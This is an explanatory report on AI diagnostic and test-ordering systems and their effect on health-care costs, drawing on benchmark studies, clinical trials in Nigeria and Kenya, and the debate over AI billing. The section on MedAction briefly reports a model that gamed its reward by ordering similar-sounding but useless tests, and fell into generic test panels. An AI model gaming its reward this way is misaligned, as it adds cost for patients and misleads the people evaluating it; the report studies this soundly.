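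Reports disagree about whose costs MAI-DxO undercuts. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its costs at a half to a third of the doctors'. 박 gives the same fractions but compares MAI-DxO with existing systems. 박's comparison fits the 2025 figures better, because the budgeted MAI-DxO cost 31% as much as o3 alone but 81% as much as the physicians. Newer models could have changed both comparisons.

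Much of the improvement in accuracy came from stronger underlying models, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). MAI-DxO improved accuracy further, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models, but by only 3.3 points for o3, which was already accurate. The main benefit for o3 was lower cost, and the same may be true of other strong models.

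The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

### Hard cases and ordinary visits

These results partly agree with the *NEJM AI* study. Without MAI-DxO, o3 spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians, close to the 3.2 times in that study. GPT-4o was an exception and spent slightly less than the physicians. Nori and colleagues found that the more accurate models generally spent more, because they considered more diseases and ordered tests to rule them out.

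The larger difference is that none of the patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives for this reason. In the cost study, by contrast, the physicians ordered no test at two-thirds of the visits. MAI-DxO's record on hard cases is therefore evidence that it chooses well among tests, but not that it can recognize when a patient needs none.

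The benchmark's rules also don't allow the system to wait and see whether symptoms go away, and each case ends with a named diagnosis. A system tuned for this task might keep investigating a headache that would have cleared up by itself.

False alarms are probably too rare in the benchmark as well. When a system orders a test that is missing from the case file, the Gatekeeper generates a result consistent with the patient's disease. A needless blood panel still adds to the bill, but it is less likely than one run on a real patient to produce a stray abnormal value that leads the system to order more tests.

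The emergency cases are closer to everyday practice, but a score for correct diagnoses doesn't measure how often a system tests a patient who should go home. Researchers could measure that by running MAI-DxO on the cost study's 200 notes and allowing "no test now" as an answer.

### Training a model to choose tests

MAI-DxO changes how a model works on a case but leaves the model unchanged. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models to choose tests. It turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. A model sees the patient's history and examination, orders tests in turn and revises its diagnosis after each result.

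The researchers first trained a model with 27 billion parameters on examples from other LLMs, then trained it further by rewarding good attempts. The model earned 1 point for a correct final diagnosis. It could earn up to 0.4 more for ordering tests that appeared in the case report, but a test counted only if the model's leading diagnosis did not move further from the correct one after the result. The model lost points for repeating a test under another name.

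On 100 rare-disease cases, priced at Medicare rates, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Test cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.46 | $841 | about $1,830 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | $1,162 | about $1,870 |
| MedAction model | 0.70 | $1,011 | about $1,440 |

The trained model was more accurate than o3-mini and cost 13% less. It cost 20% more than before training because it kept ordering tests for longer, so the training taught it to use tests better rather than to order fewer. The extra $170 per case came with 24 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $710 per additional correct diagnosis.

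The comparison with o3-mini may not be quite fair. The trained model's prompt limited it to one test per turn and advised that a focused investigation usually takes two to four tests. Hsu and colleagues took o3-mini's main accuracy scores from an earlier experiment with a different prompt, and its costs may come from that experiment too.

When trained without a setting that encourages varied choices, the model tended to settle on a few generic templates and order the same common panels whatever the patient's symptoms. These orders closely resemble the boilerplate panel in the cost study's AI care plans. This doesn't prove that commercial chatbots acquired the habit in the same way, but it shows that reward-based training can produce it.

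Rewarding a model for ordering tests that resembled the right ones also failed, because the model learned to order similar-sounding tests that didn't help the diagnosis.

The rewards didn't account for prices, so a natural next step would be to subtract points for spending. If the penalty for $10,000 of tests equaled the reward for one correct diagnosis, a $400 scan would be worth ordering only if it raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 4 percentage points. An $8 blood count would need to raise it by only 0.08 percentage points, so this penalty would do little to discourage cheap panels.

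The penalty for a panel should therefore include the follow-up tests and appointments it can lead to. Watson and colleagues estimated 710 extra GP appointments for every 1,000 people who had inflammation tests. At an assumed $100 per appointment, that is $71 for each person tested, several times the price of a blood count.

Adding prices would not fix the choice of training cases, though. Case reports describe unusual diseases, and the simulator returns "unavailable" for any test the report doesn't mention, including many sensible routine ones. A model trained this way learns that a routine test may waste a turn. Its training includes no healthy patients with a slightly abnormal liver value, so it can't learn when such a result needs no follow-up.

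### Letting guidelines choose the scan

Another approach takes the final choice away from the model. For emergency scans, Yao and colleagues had Claude pick only a topic in the American College of Radiology's criteria, and ordinary software then chose the scan. They reasoned that LLMs are better at describing a patient's condition than at choosing a scan for it, and their results supported this.

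This division of work also makes mistakes easier to find. It takes a doctor less time to check whether "suspected blood clot in the lung" describes the patient than to check the reasoning behind a list of scans. When the radiologists revise their criteria, a hospital can update the software without retraining the model. But a wrong match can make a needless scan look well supported. If the model classes a mild, familiar headache as a sudden, severe one, the software will approve a scan the patient doesn't need.

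The same method could control some of the blood tests in the cost study. Software could check the patient's age, weight and earlier results before approving an HbA1c test as diabetes screening. Thyroid screening is harder to control this way, because the Preventive Services Task Force makes no recommendation for or against it.

Hospitals would therefore have to decide what the software does when no guideline covers an order. Blocking all such orders would stop many boilerplate panels but also some useful tests for patients with unusual symptoms, while allowing them all would let most of the panels through. A reasonable compromise would be to ask the doctor for a reason, although doctors may start clicking through these requests if they appear too often.

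Guideline software could also make a frugal prompt safer. The chatbot would write a short plan, and the software would add any missing test that a guideline clearly recommends for that patient. The plan could still leave out useful tests that guidelines don't cover.

### What a fair benchmark needs

Aran told Stanford Health Policy that the next advance should be "systems that know what is enough". To measure that, a benchmark needs to mix patients who need a test with patients who don't. It should include closely matched pairs, as the *Annals* study did, but ask for a full care plan. Asking about a single test prompts the AI to consider whether that test is needed, and the benchmark is meant to measure whether it makes that judgment unprompted.

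It also needs separate scores for errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose the physicians in the cost study were right at all 200 visits, so that 133 patients needed no test and 67 needed at least one. Four imaginary chatbots might score as follows:

| Chatbot | Patients tested needlessly | Patients wrongly left untested | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests everyone | 133 | 0 | 33.5% |
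| Tests no one | 0 | 67 | 66.5% |
| Cautious | 20 | 3 | 88.5% |
| Frugal | 8 | 15 | 88.5% |

The cautious and frugal chatbots have the same overall score, but the frugal one leaves five times as many patients without a test they need. A chatbot that tests no one scores much higher than one that tests everyone because most of these patients need no test. If the benchmark contained only the 67 patients who need tests, the chatbot that tests everyone would score 100%.

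The simulated patients should also behave like real ones. Healthy patients should have abnormal results as often as they do in real laboratory testing, and the cost of following up those results should count towards the total. An AI system should be able to recommend waiting, and the simulation should then show whether the patient recovers or comes back worse. This would let researchers distinguish a harmless delay from one that allows a cancer to spread.

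Serious missed diagnoses are rare, so the benchmark would have to be large. If a chatbot missed none of 67 patients with a serious disease, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 such patients with no misses.

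## What would happen if people followed the advice?

The $216 gap between the AI plans and the physicians' plans becomes real spending only if somebody orders the extra care. A doctor might accept a chatbot's suggestion, a patient might ask for a test that a chatbot mentioned, or a service might let AI order tests with little review. Researchers have measured doctors' use of AI suggestions in working clinics. There is very little evidence on what patients do, and there seem to be no figures for AI that orders tests on its own.

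### When a health worker decides

The most detailed evidence comes from the trial that Abaluck and colleagues ran at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. Twenty-one community health workers, who train for three years but are not doctors, saw 660 patients and could revise their care plans after getting feedback from an LLM. The clinics' physicians provided the care, so the health workers' test orders were hypothetical.

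The researchers wrote the prompt to discourage excessive testing. Even so, the LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and about one in four concerned laboratory tests. The health workers followed 45% of the test suggestions, and a third of the plans ended up with different tests. The 45% is probably the best available figure for how often AI advice about tests turns into orders, although some of the suggestions were to drop a test.

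The researchers looked closely at three common tests. The table gives the share of patients whose plan included each one:

| Test | Health worker, before feedback | Health worker, after feedback | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The health workers already ordered tests about twice as often as the physicians. The feedback moved their malaria testing slightly closer to the physicians' rate but increased their use of the other two tests by more than half, widening the gap. The physicians missed about the same share of the disease with far fewer tests.

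To find out whether the changes were useful, the researchers offered all three tests to patients with relevant symptoms. By their count, the feedback removed 31 malaria tests, one of which was positive, and added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, of which two were positive. The LLM changed which tests the health workers ordered much more than the total number, which rose by only 11.

The LLM also doesn't seem to have picked the right patients for anaemia tests. Only 3.7% of the added tests were positive, compared with 11% in the researchers' broad screening, but that is one positive result where about three would be expected, so the difference could easily be chance. The lost malaria case can't really be blamed on the LLM, which had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

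The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement overall. Slightly fewer plans lacked a needed medicine or piece of advice, but the number of tests these physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes found much more improvement. In a selected group of 59 patients, they judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians' ratings implied a fall of 3.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

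Much of this disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep up treatment. Either way, people who review only written plans can reach different conclusions from those who have met the patient. Any attempt to judge the extra orders in the *NEJM AI* study from its notes would need to take this into account.

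The trial also provides some evidence that poor descriptions of patients account for some of the wrong tests LLMs suggest, but not most of them. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the number of test suggestions that agreed with the physician's plan rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and the number that moved away from it fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

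### Trials in Kenya

A larger trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI in ordinary care with real orders. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an LLM that checked their notes. Clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the United States.

Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool appeared safe, and any short-term benefit was probably modest.

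The trial's main results don't include the number of tests ordered, but they do include spending on antibiotics. Clinicians in both groups prescribed antibiotics about equally often, but the AI group's cost less because its clinicians made more cost-conscious choices, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This suggests that AI advice doesn't have to make care more expensive, at least when the choice is between drugs rather than between testing and waiting.

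Michigan Public (2026) describes a case where extra care was clearly worthwhile. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and, with the AI tool checking the work, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home.

An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reported better results. Clinicians using the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, ran that study with Penda Health, which operates the clinics. The reviewers also worked from patient records, the method that gave more favorable results in Nigeria.

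These trials don't show what American doctors would do. American doctors have more training than the Nigerian health workers, so they may reject more bad advice. But they can also order tests that cost far more than the urine tests added in Kano, which cost about 50 cents each.

In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% reported using AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023, as Littrell reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims...* (2026). That figure includes uses such as drafting notes, so it doesn't measure how many doctors ask a chatbot what to order.

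Liability could push doctors toward following AI advice or away from it. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a podcast that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care is exposed to liability if the patient is harmed. That should make doctors wary of unusual treatments, but it probably does much less to discourage an extra blood count, which rarely harms anyone directly. Doctors might well worry more about rejecting a suggested test and missing a cancer, because there would be a record of the suggestion.

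### When a patient asks for the test

A chatbot can also affect spending even if the doctor never uses it. In a February 2026 survey by the Russian company Invitro, 20.9% of respondents said they would definitely have additional tests if AI recommended them, and about a quarter already used AI to plan their tests, Hi-News.ru reports. Invitro sells laboratory tests, so it has an interest in publicising these results. The 20.9% figure also reflects intentions, and people often don't do what they say they would.

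*More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients in China, found that they used LLMs before, during and after medical visits. One patient asked an LLM to compare three surgical options. Another, whose blood tests had not explained a fever, asked one to go through the possible causes one by one. Such a patient might return to the doctor with a list of further tests, but diaries from a small group can't establish how often that happens.

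The share of chatbot-suggested tests that patients go on to have is unknown. Patients have to ask for the tests and, for most scans and referrals, a doctor has to agree. If a fifth of patients asked for everything the chatbot suggested and doctors agreed to half of it, a tenth of the suggested care would take place. Patients who buy blood tests directly from a laboratory don't need a doctor to agree.

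Researchers could measure this by asking patients, before a visit, which tests a chatbot had recommended, then checking which ones the doctor ordered. They would need a comparison group, since some patients would have asked for the same tests after reading a website.

### When nobody reviews the orders

The cost study says that using the systems without a clinician "could carry the full excess we measured" (TechTarget). The warning is reasonable, but it is inferred from written plans. Measuring the excess in practice would require a service in which AI places real orders and a comparable group of patients whose doctors decide what to order.

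Such services face practical obstacles in the United States. According to epocrates, insurers have no payment category for care delivered without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules assume that a human is supervising. A service could satisfy those rules by having a doctor sign each AI order after looking at it for a few seconds, but its costs might then be close to those of AI working alone.

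### What the extra care could add up to

A simple formula connects the gap per visit to national spending:

extra spending = visits × share using AI × share of the extra cost acted on × $216

Suppose there are one billion visits a year, AI gives advice at 30% of them, and people act on 10% of the extra cost:

1,000,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 × $216 ≈ $6.5 billion

The one billion is an assumed round number, in the region of the yearly total for visits to US doctors' offices. The two percentages are assumptions as well, so the result illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. Changing them makes an enormous difference:

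| Share of visits using AI | Share of extra cost acted on | Extra spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $1.1 billion |
| 30% | 10% | $6.5 billion |
| 30% | 45% | $29 billion |
| 100% | 100% | $216 billion |

The 45% is the share of test suggestions that the Nigerian health workers followed. It may be a poor guide to the share of *cost*, because a doctor is probably more willing to accept a cheap blood test than a scan or a referral. Someone who accepted the whole $60 boilerplate panel and rejected everything else would accept most of the items on the list but only 28% of a $216 excess. The last row would apply only if AI were used in every visit and everyone followed all of its advice.

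The $6.5 billion is about 0.13% of the roughly $5 trillion the United States spends on health care each year, but it exceeds the $4.4 billion that Kim and Fendrick estimated for 47 low-value services in Medicare. The cost study's frugal prompt cut the gap to about $39, which gives $1.2 billion under the same assumptions.

The formula leaves out some large effects. Testing cascades and the higher prices that private insurers pay would increase the total. Early treatment of a disease that the doctor would have missed could reduce the total. The number of visits might also change, since a chatbot can reassure some patients enough to stay at home and worry others into making an appointment.

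### Will AI raise health spending overall?

Test orders are only one way AI affects health spending, and economists disagree about its total effect. In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue that AI is more likely to raise spending than to slow it in the short to medium term, even as it improves access to care and the quality of that care. They call their analysis a thought exercise. Their main reason is that most American providers still work under fee-for-service, in which insurers pay separately for each test, visit or procedure. They also point to the market power of large hospitals and insurers.

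Suppose a blood panel costs a clinic $20 to run and an insurer pays $60 for it. Under fee-for-service, the clinic earns $40 each time a doctor accepts the chatbot's suggestion to order one. If the insurer instead pays the clinic a fixed amount per patient per year, each accepted suggestion costs the clinic $20. A clinic on fixed payments therefore has a good reason to install a frugal prompt, which would reduce a fee-for-service clinic's profit. How much of the $216 is spent may depend as much on who sets up the chatbot as on the model.

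*The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026) considers the savings AI could make possible. A commonly quoted figure is $200 billion to $360 billion a year, mostly from automation, decision support and more efficient operations. AJMC's *Experts Weigh Cost-Saving Promises of AI in Health Care* (2026) attributes this figure to "industry analyses", but cites a source for a much smaller sum, $13.3 billion from automating administrative work. The larger range matches a 2023 estimate that Sahni published with the Harvard economist David Cutler and two others.

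These positions conflict less than they seem to. Estimates of available savings describe what AI could save if organisations used it to cut waste, while Kocher and colleagues predict what organisations will do given how they earn money. A hospital that needs fewer billing clerks has lower costs, but patients and insurers save nothing unless the hospital also lowers its prices.

At the meeting AJMC covered, Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, said "we don't know yet" what AI will do to total spending. Neprash gave examples of both savings and added spending. Software that builds a 3D model of the heart's arteries from a CT scan can replace a more invasive test, but software that rereads old scans for unrelated problems can lead to new rounds of follow-up care.

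The most prominent argument in 2026 has been about billing. Hospitals use AI to document visits and choose billing codes, and a more serious diagnosis usually brings a higher payment. This can raise spending without adding tests, and the cost study did not measure it. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* linked about $2.3 billion of spending to aggressive, AI-enabled coding. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that a later analysis by the association put the cost to its insurers at $942 million over two years, with no matching rise in treatment.

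The association represents companies that pay these bills, so it benefits if regulators restrict the tools. Its evidence is also indirect. The first analysis found patterns in insurance claims but did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used, as DHInsights (2026) points out. The American Hospital Association, whose members receive the disputed payments, calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and says that hospital patients have become older and sicker. The companies that sell the tools say their products correct years of incomplete records. That may be true, but the corrections would still raise spending.

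Less partisan evidence gives the insurers some support. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs for employer health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and names providers' AI documentation tools among the largest drivers, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). But AI ranks first only among new pressures, and labour and supplies still account for more of the increase (Fortune, 2026).

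In a survey of 93 insurance companies, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a service before the patient receives it (KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*). Prior authorization could block some of the scans a chatbot proposes, but it is unlikely to stop many blood panels, since insurers seldom require approval for an $8 test.

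### Who should approve the orders?

The cost study says the clinician who has seen the patient should make the final decision. Six large American physician organisations took a similar position on 30 September 2026, as Littrell reports. The day before, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The organisations, which have an interest in protecting their members' authority and income, replied that doctors evaluate patients in context and take responsibility for their care.

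By contrast, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor check its work makes the results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding AI to people's work helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people to the AI's work hurt when the AI was better. One explanation is that experts tend to overrule good advice from an algorithm. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that one co-author, Neal Khosla, runs the AI health company Curai Health, and another, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

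For test orders, the argument depends on whether AI is better than doctors at deciding when to test. The essay cites MAI-DxO's lower costs on difficult cases as evidence that AI already surpasses doctors at choosing tests within a budget. Those cases included no healthy patients, so they are a poor guide to visits where the best decision may be to order no tests.

However, the Nigerian trial shows a weakness in relying on human review. Of the LLM's test suggestions, 40% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, compared with 43% of the suggestions the health workers accepted. They rejected more than half of the test suggestions but were barely better than chance at choosing which ones to reject. They also reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. This kind of review would reduce spending on unnecessary tests mainly by reducing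 testing overall, including useful tests.

Doctors might choose better, and their task would be easier with fewer orders to review. Medicare is testing a version of this for prior authorization in six states, where AI can approve requests that clearly meet the coverage rules and passes the rest to human reviewers. Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health takes part, told the AJMC meeting that the AI "can never say no". Guideline software could sort a chatbot's plan similarly, leaving clinicians to review only the orders that no guideline clearly supports.

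All of this assumes a clinician is available. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests LLMs on fever cases in Nigeria, reports that the country has about 30,000 primary health centres for 220 million people and fewer than one community health worker for every 5,000 patients. Health workers without decision support send some feverish patients to hospital unnecessarily and fail to refer others who should go. In such a clinic, an LLM that orders a few needless 50-cent tests could be well worth having if it also catches a dangerous infection.

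That benefit has not yet been demonstrated. The same paper cites an evaluation in Kenya in which 7.8% of an LLM's management recommendations were actively harmful. In the World Bank edition of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.
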